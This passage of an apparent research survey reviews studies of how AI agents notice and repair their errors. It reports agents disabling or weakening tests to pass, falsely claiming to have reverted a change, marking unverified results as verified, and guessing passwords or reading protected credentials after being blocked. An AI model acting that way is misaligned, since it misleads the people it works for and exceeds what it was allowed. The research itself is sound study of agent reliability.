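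The order of coding and testing also matters. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), tests that language models wrote after seeing faulty code detected 14 percent of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example with a function that compares two pieces of text. The model wrote a test expecting "true" when it saw the correct code, but one expecting "false" when it saw a faulty version, treating the bug as the intended behaviour.

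Independent tests would not catch every error, because a model can misread a requirement the same way in both the code and the tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) evaluates a system that revises code and tests together, using the results of each round. In most of its failures, the final code passed the agent's tests but failed the hidden ones. In less than 10 percent of failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or dropped a good test to keep bad code.

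An agent's own checks sometimes catch its wrong assumptions. In the faulty-claims study, Qwen3.8 assumed that a software library would treat the version numbers 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected the assumption when one of its checks failed. Unlike in the NodeBB example, the actual result came from the library, which the agent had not written, so the agent's belief could affect only the expected result.

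### Correcting one's own text

A model may also be worse at correcting an error because the error appears in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. A model that corrects the error in the first condition evidently has the information needed to correct it in the second.

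The materials ranged from trivial questions to school mathematics with planted errors and harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

B = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's own text) / P(correct answer | same error in the user's message)

B measures how much less often a model corrects an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message. It is 0 when the position makes no difference and 1 when the model never corrects the error in its own text. One model answered 90.6 percent of the trivial questions correctly when the error came from the user and 46.2 percent when it was in its own reply, so its B was 1 − 0.462 / 0.906, or 0.49. The average B across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 0.645.

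Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models were already able to correct the error. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and seldom show anyone correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent.

The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design, though. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after writing "The answer is 3" itself. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from that of its position in the conversation. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the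 knowledge to correct the rest.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found further support for the effect. Relabelling a model's own claim as someone else's improved correction more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim. However, each setting had only 30 cases, and the method can be used only after someone has found the false claim.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. Let hₜ be the model's internal state after it has produced t words or word fragments. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance at one step changes the next state, and the product of these matrices, F, describes its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. Roughly, disturbances fade if ρ is below 1 and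 persist or grow otherwise. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory is inconsistent. Where it predicts a blind spot, the threshold κ* is zero or negative, so any word should cure it, and Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" with ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, but at that value their theorem predicts no blind spot to cure. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold and then states the reverse. They do report higher values of ρ in two text models with large blind spots than in two with small ones, but the two pairs were also trained differently.

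All this work on the blind spot tests how models continue or judge text. An agent also acts between its statements and receives new observations, which give it more chances to reconsider. Many current agents use reasoning models, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in most of those. Still, the agents in *FeatureArc* and *BOBA* left most of their errors uncorrected.

Tsui suggests that one model could avoid the problem by passing its work to another. Cuadron and Gupta tested something close to this by having ten models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code without being told who had written them. Half of the pieces were wrong, and the models could run their own tests. Their verdicts were right 53 percent of the time. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

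## Visible errors that agents fail to repair

Silent assumptions can persist because little in the run reveals them, but agents also leave errors in place after contradicting evidence or an explicit error message has exposed them. Sometimes the agent ignores the evidence or responds to it without fixing the error, and sometimes the evidence disappears before anyone can use it.

### Evidence that agents ignore

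Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide a task between them. Twenty-nine runs came from Magentic-One, where an orchestrating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles, and the other seven came from a mixture of systems. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, then checked whether anything in the run contradicted that error before the failure appeared.

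| Contradicting evidence before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| No agent received it | 1 |
| The run contained none | 27 |

The evidence was present in 68 of the runs (72 percent), and in 60 of those (88 percent) an agent received it but did not use it. In 32 runs the evidence was already available when the error began, so an agent could have avoided the error by using it.

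In the 41 runs where no agent mentioned the evidence, the agents seem not to have noticed it, although an agent may notice something without writing it down. In the other 19, the agent did notice. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A language model, Claude, did all of this annotation. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a record according to a written protocol. Wang, Wen and colleagues give no figure for agreement with human annotators. Their one outside check used 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the error within one step of the human label in 52 of them. This gives some support for Claude's error locations, but it doesn't test whether the contradicting evidence was as clear as Claude judged.

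The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent used the evidence, removed the error and finished the task. The 88 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often agents ignore evidence in general. Some agents also lost the chance to use what they had seen. In just over half of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

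An agent can accept one part of an observation and ignore another. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a written memory of a simulated house. The memory listed the agent as being in the bathroom and a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the room was the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, although it saw the empty pot each time. This is a single selected run, but the same observation contradicted both beliefs, so a difference in detectability does not obviously explain why the agent corrected only one.

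### Responses that keep the error

An agent, tool or verifier flagged that the work had gone wrong in 29 of the 95 failed runs (31 percent). The warning came from the agent that made the error or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from a different agent in 3. In 14 more runs, agents expressed doubt without identifying a problem, for example by asking for a check that nobody carried out. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded some response in 34 runs, including a few where nobody had flagged a problem. The response was usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

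The new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed one. Suppose an agent believes that a report is on a company's old website, but the company has moved it to a new one. The agent's searches find nothing, and the orchestrator notes that the work is going in circles. It writes a new plan to try different search terms and, when that fails too, another to browse the site's menus. Each plan is a reasonable response to the last failure, but they all assume the report is on the old website, so the agent ends up in the same loop. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would often not have helped either, because in 56 of the 95 runs the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

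The agents fully repaired none of the recorded errors, a result that the method nearly guarantees. The annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, and an error that the agents had fully removed would rarely qualify. Agents in these runs did repair some errors. In 11 runs the human label marked an earlier step than Claude's, and in most of those cases the agents had repaired the earlier error before a different one caused the run to fail. The study therefore gives good evidence about how recovery goes wrong, but it can't reliably show how often that happens.

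Sometimes the agent responds to a visible problem but misidentifies its cause. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes agents that edit files with a search-and-replace command. If the search text doesn't match, the command changes nothing but still reports success. The tests then keep failing, which is an explicit signal, but the edit error that caused it is silent. The agent concludes that its reasoning about the bug was wrong and tries another approach, although its first fix never took effect.

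Other agents try to fix the right error but fail, even when it is among the most visible kinds, such as a syntax error. *Wink* (2026) reviewed hundreds of runs that programmers had marked with a "dislike" in their editing software. In one common pattern, the agent got stuck in a loop, for example repeatedly failing to fix a syntax error it had introduced.

*FeatureArc* reports more favourable results once an agent notices an error. Its agents missed nearly all the errors left by earlier stages but repaired about two-thirds of the few they noticed. Wang, Wu and colleagues had three language models label each case by majority vote, and one of the researchers, who had not seen the labels, agreed with them on 56 of 60 cases.

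The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because *FeatureArc* counts stages whether or not the agent recovered, while the multi-agent study started from failures. The errors also differed in visibility. Agents in *FeatureArc* received no feedback on a failed stage, so most of the errors they missed were silent, as the view about signals would predict.

When agents in *FeatureArc* did have an explicit signal, they often dismissed it. In 367 stages, about 14 percent of the total, the last test the agent ran failed. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but did so in only 23 of the 321 stages.

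Many of these dismissals may have been correct. Stages that ended with a failed test passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for stages that ended with a pass, so a failed test was only a weak sign that the new behaviour was wrong. The count also leaves out every test failure that an agent fixed before finishing, since those stages ended with a pass. Still, agents seldom checked their explanation for a failure, even when they could have done so with a single command.

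### Agents that carry on after they are blocked

In the cases so far, someone had to judge afterwards how visible the error was in the run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set the standard in advance. The study took 102 solvable programming tasks and introduced faults into the agent's environment, such as a read-only folder or a missing software package. With six of the twelve faults, the agent could not get any further without outside help. In those cases, the right response was to try the reasonable remedies, then stop and report the problem. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had up to 80 steps for each run.

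For each fault, the researchers listed the outputs that together show that the agent needs help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only an administrator could change. By step 5, the computer had refused its edit, and the agent had checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. These results were sufficient evidence that it needed help, but it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

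Let t\* be the step at which a run first contains sufficient evidence, B the limit of 80 steps, and N the number of tool calls after t\*. The share of the remaining budget that the agent spends is

S = N / (B − t\*)

With the six lasting faults, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6 percent of runs, at step 7.5 on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average. Putting these averages into the formula gives 38.9 / 72.5, or about 54 percent of the remaining budget. About a third of the runs used up the whole budget. Neither GPT-5.6 model ever ran out of steps, while Kimi K2.5 did in at least 73 percent of its runs.

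Chen and colleagues call this mismatch the *evidence-action gap*. Some agents also took unauthorised actions, such as guessing passwords, reading protected credentials or disabling tests. They did this in 3.9 percent of runs overall and 18.0 percent of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, always after the evidence was sufficient. That order is partly to be expected, because the evidence usually arrived within the first tenth of the available steps and most actions of any kind came later.

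A second version of the experiment gave the agents an additional tool that ended the run and asked a person for help, along with instructions on when to use it. Agents still collected the evidence around step 7.5, but the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. Agents in the first version could also have stopped, by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. Because the agents' behaviour changed so much while the evidence stayed the same, a lack of evidence can't explain why they kept going.

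The tool sometimes led agents to give up on temporary faults. In ten runs, the agent asked for help and stopped with nothing done, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of the ten runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, which had never tended to keep running until its budget ran out.

This experiment tests whether the agent chooses the right response. It measures repair only indirectly because the agent had no permitted way to remove the fault, as with the explicit permanent faults in ToolMaze. The experiment also defines sufficient evidence by the outputs the agent received, and an agent can receive all of them without connecting them. Some of the gap may therefore come from failing to understand the evidence rather than failing to act on it.

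### Error messages that get lost

An error signal can also exist in a system without reaching an agent or a person in a usable form. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents from a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent messages to its owner. In each incident, something had failed but the automated checks reported no problem for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70 percent of cases, a person discovered the failure by reading the assistant's messages.

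One nightly job used a language model to find common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the model service returned an error. The program that handled the replies wrote its error log to the same output as its results, so it saved lines such as "HTTP Error 400" where it should have saved summaries. A language model then received those lines with instructions to find themes in them. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent the analysis to its owner as an ordinary digest. Sending the log to a separate output was enough to fix the problem.

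In another incident, the software stored an automatic system alert in the chat history as a normal message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

Wu classes four incidents as fabricated reports, but only these two began with the text of an error or alert. In the third, a model call failed and ordinary backup code, with no language model involved, produced a report that looked normal. In the fourth, the model drew a false conclusion from accurate information. A signal can therefore disappear when a model turns an error message into a fabricated report, but this was rare in Wu's record.

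More often, error messages lost information on the way or vanished. For two days, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was that a backup provider's free allowance had run out, and the provider's original response included this. Three programs passed the response along, each dropping part of it, and the version that reached the owner no longer contained the cause. Such a message still lets someone notice the error but does little to help them find its source.

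Wu, who built and ran the system, classified the incidents with an AI assistant and without independent annotators. The study includes only failures with a silent phase, so it can't show what share of all error messages get lost.

### Signals that agents remove

Agents sometimes suppress the signal of an error themselves. For example, one agent assumed that the dates in a payments file were month first. If the file contains a payment for 13 April, written 13/04, the program stops with an error because there is no thirteenth month. That message could expose the false assumption, but the agent could also tell the program to skip any row it can't read. This would make the error silent and also larger. If the file has one payment for every day of a 365-day year, the program would skip the 221 payments dated after the twelfth of a month, put 132 of the remaining 144 in the wrong month, and print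 twelve ordinary-looking totals.

According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, engineers who use AI coding tools a lot regularly see them produce code that catches errors broadly and keeps running, so it appears to work even though parts of it have failed. This is a description of experience rather than a measurement.

User reports show the same pattern. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety incidents among problems that people had reported with coding tools. In 122 of them (22.3 percent), one contributing factor was that the agent pursued a visible sign of success, such as a passing test, rather than correct software. One agent that had to resolve mismatched data types instead disabled the code that checked the data, which made the errors go away.

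In another of these incidents, an agent changed a configuration file after being told to leave existing code alone, and the system would no longer start. The developer pointed this out, which is about as explicit a signal as an agent can get. The agent replied that it had reversed the change, but the change was still there. Because users reported these cases, we can't tell from them how often agents respond properly to the same kind of complaint.

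*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways agents silence tests in programming tasks, including weakening what a test checks, changing its stored expected results and marking it to be skipped.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. The experiment altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent that did so would fail these tests, so any pass meant that the agent had tampered with a test or written code to suit the test instead of the specification. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, the average cheating rate across models was 33 percent with a single attempt, and 38 percent when agents could submit several times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. The same feedback raised the success rate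 on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

More feedback thus led to more real solutions and more false ones. In the altered tasks, a failed test didn't mean that the code was wrong, so the experiment measures agents' willingness to get rid of error signals more than their failure to repair errors. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, having an honest alternative helped some models. When agents could flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. All of these models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

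### Whether weak evidence explains the failures

Much of this may still be consistent with the view that repair depends on detectability, if agents overlook contradicting evidence because it is hard to see. Such evidence is a weaker signal than an error message, which reports a problem explicitly. The agent has to recognise that an observation matters and connect it with a belief it may have formed many steps earlier.

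The reply works well for the 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence. Claude was reading those runs to find an error and already knew that they had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to spot than it was for an agent busy with the task. The reply also fits the earlier errors that agents missed in *FeatureArc*. A case study in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) shows the same pattern with errors that agents did repair. After a small change to jsoup, a library for processing web pages, some tests failed and others still passed but had become outdated. All three agents repaired the failing tests. One agent, whose run the researchers examined closely, looked for affected tests by running them and stopped once everything passed, so it could not have found the outdated ones.

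But the reply can't explain the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Those agents had already noticed the evidence, so making it easier to notice would not obviously have helped. The reply also can't explain the agents that looped on their own syntax errors, or those that disabled a check because it had failed. The failed check strongly affected what this last group did, but they responded by removing the check.

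In another test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom asked for help even when it had a tool for doing so. The researchers added a monitor that checked the outputs the agent had already received for known patterns, such as a refused edit followed by a failed attempt to change permissions. When it found one, the monitor reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a request for help with the errors already filled in. The share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. The researchers removed the fault when the agent asked for help, so the share of tasks solved also rose, from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

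The monitor used only information that the agent had already seen. If the improvement counts as a gain in detectability, detectability must include how prominent the information is as well as how much it reveals. The reminder also suggested what to do next, which may account for part of the improvement. In more than half of the blocked runs, the agent still didn't ask for help.

These failures limit how much a signal can help, but they don't contradict the claim that it makes repair more likely. Testing that claim requires comparing explicit errors with silent ones, and most of these studies have no matching silent errors.

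## Repair rates across all errors in ordinary runs

Many studies of agent errors start from failed runs. This sample is biased because it contains the errors that agents left in place but few of those they repaired. It can show which errors survive, but not how often agents repair each kind.

Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, half of them visible and half silent, and repair 90 percent of the visible ones and 30 percent of the silent ones. That leaves 50 visible errors and 350 silent ones, so 87.5 percent of the survivors are silent. But the same errors would survive if agents repaired both kinds equally often and 87.5 percent of the errors had been silent to begin with:

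| | Visible errors made | Silent errors made | Visible repaired | Silent repaired | Visible left | Silent left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals matter | 500 | 500 | 90% | 30% | 50 | 350 |
| Signals don't matter | 125 | 875 | 60% | 60% | 50 | 350 |

Let s be the share of all errors that are silent, and let r₁ and r₂ be the repair rates for visible and silent errors. The ratio of silent to visible errors among the survivors is

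s / (1 − s) × (1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁)

This gives 1 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 in the first case and 7 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 7 in the second. A study can calculate this product from the surviving errors alone, but it must also count the repaired errors to find the two factors.

### Silent errors in bug reports

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs that appear only when a model produces a particular output and the surrounding software handles it badly. Users had reported the bugs in two open-source coding agents that run in a terminal (Codex and Gemini-CLI) and two open-source toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 bugs, followed by 71 crashes, 34 cases where an error message replaced the normal output, 33 loops of repeated attempts and 9 hangs.

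In one silent case, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when its software summarized the conversation and left out the edits. The agent wrote a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. The user got no notice that the agent had lost track of its work.

These reports can't establish a repair rate for silent or other errors, because people rarely report an error that an agent has already repaired. The 108 silent errors are therefore not evidence that agents repair silent errors less often. Silent errors are probably also underrepresented in the reports. Users have to notice a silent error before they can report it, and the researchers kept only reports with enough discussion or a linked code change, which reduced the pool from 11,288 to 3,037. Crashes can attract a lot of discussion, and the report with the most engagement, at 81 comments, was about a crash.

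Many of the crashes also ended the session or left it unusable. These visible errors went unrepaired because the agent had no chance to respond, not because it read an error message and failed to act on it.

The mix of symptoms, including the share of silent errors, depended heavily on the software around the model. In Codex, 56 of 82 bugs were silent and 2 were crashes, while in LangChain 5 of 47 were silent and 37 were crashes. The same kind of mistake could produce different symptoms in different software. When a model gave a tool an argument in an unexpected form, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often passed the tool's error back to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops.

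### Repaired and unrepaired errors in ReInBench

ReInBench, a dataset by Duan and colleagues, covers 1,259 ordinary runs, some successful and some not, in which agents made 1,403 errors of their own. Agents repaired 725 of these errors, or 51.7 percent. Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers checked every annotation.

| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired |
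|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

The desktop tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary applications through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Agents repaired 54.8 percent of errors on these tasks, 22 percentage points more than on the Web tasks. The setting may not explain the difference, because the Web runs used a different model and different software. The records of the Web runs also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs.

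The rates also depend on how the annotators counted repeated errors. If an agent repaired an error and then made it again, they counted a new error, so an agent that keeps typing into the wrong field and correcting itself would have a high repair rate.

ReInBench only partly solves the selection problem, because it includes repaired errors but doesn't record which errors came with a signal. Its overall repair rate of 51.7 percent is consistent with agents repairing visible and silent errors equally often, but also with half of the errors being visible and agents repairing 90 percent of those and about 13 percent of the silent ones.

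### Delays before noticing and repair

When agents visibly noticed an error before repairing it, they usually noticed it about one step after making it. The time from noticing to repair varied more. In the desktop tasks, agents finished 73.3 percent of these repairs within two steps of noticing. The median repair came two steps after the error in desktop tasks and three steps after it in Web tasks, but the longest took 78 steps in desktop tasks and 48 in Web tasks.

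These delays are only for errors that agents repaired. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents that operated a computer through both its screen and its command line. 78.1 percent of the errors became apparent three or more steps after the agent made them, with a median of 17 steps. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order at a restaurant chain. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

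The difference between one step and 17 fits the view that agents repair errors that show up early. But the one-step figure comes from successful repairs and the 17-step figure from failed runs, and the two studies also measured different events. Hu and colleagues recorded when the error became explicit in the run, whether or not the agent noticed it.

In 172 of ReInBench's repairs, or 24 percent, there was no observable moment when the agent noticed the error. Many of these errors probably disappeared as a by-product of other work, as when an agent types text into the wrong box and later reloads the page for another reason. Excluding these cases, agents repaired 553 of the 1,403 errors, or 39.4 percent.

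### Predicting repair when an error occurs

If detectability determines repair, the information available when an error occurs should help predict whether the agent will repair it. Duan and colleagues trained a program, ReCoF, to predict this from the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including the environment's response to the mistaken action. They tested it on 238 errors from desktop tasks that were not in its training data.

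ReCoF correctly predicted whether an error would be repaired for 73.8 percent of the errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.5 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1 percent of those by Kimi K2.5. The published scores imply that always predicting a repair would have been right 56, 63 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, so ReCoF did 10 to 18 percentage points better. Its macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to repaired and unrepaired errors, was 73 to 74 percent for each model.

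Repair is thus partly predictable from what has happened by the time of the error. ReCoF's inputs would include any immediate error message, along with the agent's reasoning, the state of the screen and the difficulty of the task. Duan and colleagues didn't test how much a message contributes by itself.

After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in that run and 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. But this comparison also has a selection problem, because a type of error the agent has already repaired once may simply be easy to repair.

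### Recovery after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports less favourable results. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each run, and about 1,100 runs contained one. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5 percent of these runs. In 38.5 percent, their reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When agents noticed it, an error message had usually prompted them. They caught the mistake without such a prompt in only about one run in seven, which supports the link between signals and noticing.

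The 30.5 percent measures recovery per run, while ReInBench's 51.7 percent measures repair per error. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day, corrects the date, and then books the wrong hotel. ReInBench would count one repair out of two errors, while Rahman and colleagues would count a run that did not recover. Now suppose an agent accidentally pays a bill twice and never asks for the money back, but the task's test doesn't check for a second payment. ReInBench would count an unrepaired error, while Rahman and colleagues would count a recovery.

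In ReInBench, agents completed the task in only 60.0 percent of the runs in which they repaired every error, but they also completed it in 20.6 percent of the runs in which they repaired none. Agents that repaired only some of the errors did no better than those that repaired none, completing the task in 18.0 percent of runs.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) started agents from a point just after an error and checked separately whether they repaired the error and whether they completed the task. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the original error remained in 40 of the 84 successful runs, and some of these still had a duplicate payment.

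The two studies also count different errors. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from a solution, whereas ReInBench also counts smaller detours, so a lower rate in the first study is unsurprising, even for the same agents.

### Software projects and terminal tasks

Rahman and colleagues found a large difference between domains. In software projects, judging by their reasoning, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76 percent of cases, yet they solved the task in 72 percent. In terminal tasks, which the study calls computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. In a smaller set of biology tasks, they often missed the mistake and failed to recover from it.

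The proposed explanation is feedback from the environment. In a software project, a failing test can expose an error, and a passing test can confirm the fix. An agent may respond to the test without writing that it made a mistake, so the researchers would count the error as unnoticed even though a signal led to its repair. If so, the software results support the claim about signals, and the measure of noticing is too strict.

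But terminals print error messages too, and the domains also differ in task difficulty. Nobody varied the amount of feedback while keeping the task the same. The pattern recurred in all four agent frameworks, so no single framework explains it. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and the differences between domains as directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

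Within each domain, agents recovered about as often when they noticed a mistake as when they didn't. In software, they recovered in 76 percent of runs either way. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18 percent of runs when they noticed the mistake and 16 percent when they didn't. Combining the domains makes noticing look harmful, as this table shows. The rates come from the study, but the numbers of runs are invented.

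| | Noticed | Recovered | Missed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 | 38 (76%) | 150 | 114 (76%) |
| Terminal | 600 | 108 (18%) | 200 | 32 (16%) |
| Both | 650 | 146 (22%) | 350 | 146 (42%) |

Noticing a mistake is associated with failure in the bottom row only because most noticed mistakes come from terminal tasks, where agents rarely recover whether or not they notice the mistake. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

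The separate rates for each domain still don't show that noticing is useless. An agent can notice and repair its first mistake, then fail because of another. It can also notice the mistake too late, and the mistakes agents notice may be the more disruptive ones. Noticing could therefore matter a great deal for repairing individual errors without changing how many tasks agents solve.

### Original errors and their consequences

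The kind of error is another possible predictor of repair. Rahman and colleagues found that reasoning and planning errors made up 46 percent of first mistakes but 35 percent of all mistakes. Execution errors, such as invalid commands, made up 24 percent of first mistakes and 45 percent of all mistakes. Most of these execution errors followed from an earlier mistake. In software projects, a step was wrong 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong step and 3.0 percent after a correct one.

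A repair rate that counts every error equally can be high even when the original mistake goes unrepaired. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a computer has an older version of a program. Five commands fail as a result, and the agent rewrites each one until it works but never questions the assumption. It has repaired five of six errors, or 83 percent, but not the one that caused the others. The five repaired errors were all visible and the unrepaired one was silent, so this run would also make visible errors look much easier to repair. It would be fairer to compare visible original mistakes with silent original mistakes.

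Rahman and colleagues don't give recovery rates for each kind of error. Dokme and colleagues compared recovery rates more directly by giving every model the same errors. They took 129 errors from ordinary runs by ten open-weight models, restored the exact state just after each error, and let different models continue from there. Most of the errors were silent. In one, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and the system reported success.

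Without help, the 12 models corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs, or 2 percent, far below ReInBench's 51.7 percent. Lower detectability may be part of the reason, since a mistaken click often shows up in the next screenshot. But Dokme and colleagues also chose only errors that changed stored data, some of which were impossible to undo, and most models had to continue from another model's work.

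Repair rates varied somewhat by type of error among the 19 errors with a known fix from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Without help, models corrected 8 of 48 cases in which an agent had acted on the wrong person or thing, 1 of 156 in which it had made an unwanted change elsewhere, and 1 of 24 in which it had entered a wrong value. But the 48 cases come from only four errors, so one easy error could account for much of the difference.

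### Whether a repair was possible

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues found a working correction for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 were impossible to correct. They could not determine whether the remaining 57 were correctable.

In one case, full correction became impossible as soon as the agent made the error. A user asked it to add a company's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no tool for that and placed an order to buy the stock instead. The agent could cancel the order, but nothing could remove it from the records.

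The researchers also followed 30 runs state by state to see when correction became impossible. In 9 runs, the mistaken action itself made correction impossible. In 14, the agent could still have corrected the error when the run ended, and the other 7 were unclear.

The lack of a fix explains only some of the unrepaired errors. Of the 57 errors with a known correction, 12 remained in every run by every model, even when the researchers gave the model help. A repair rate across all errors therefore mixes errors that agents overlooked with errors that nobody could have repaired.

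### Training and the presentation of errors

Two models can respond differently to the same visible error. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. It gave both versions the same 191 partial runs with failed tool calls and allowed each version one action to respond. The trained version corrected 41.4 percent of the errors and the original version 27.2 percent. Both had the same history and error messages, so the difference came from the training.

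How the surrounding software presents an error also matters. Of the six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters that Woo and colleagues tested, five repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37 percent of cases, although repeating it was the right response. The researchers then kept the failed call in the conversation but repeated its error message in a new user message, with a sentence of advice. This raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include both silent and explicit errors.

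*Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that agents operating a computer lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Explicit instructions to recover help a model use only the abilities it already has, and a weak model that tries to restore an earlier state can end up further from it.

### Newer models

Comparisons between generations of models have a selection problem too. A stronger model may avoid the easy errors, so the few it still makes may be harder to repair. The survey *The Horizon Gap (2026)* describes an older experiment on three models that shows this pattern. GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94 percent correctly and corrected 16.7 percent.

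In ReInBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 errors per run, compared with 1.9 for the older, related Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and repaired a share 20 percentage points higher. The gap in repair rates was almost the same on tasks where all three desktop models had made errors (64.4 versus 43.8 percent). These figures combine visible and silent errors, so the improvement may not apply to silent ones.

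*SecondChance* gives better evidence on silent errors because the models start from the same ones. Dokme and colleagues ran three OpenAI models three times on each of 37 errors with a known correction, 18 in customer service and 19 in function calling. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated user. All of its errors here arose in telephone support, and 17 of the 18 involved the wrong person or thing, such as the wrong phone line. These are the results without help:

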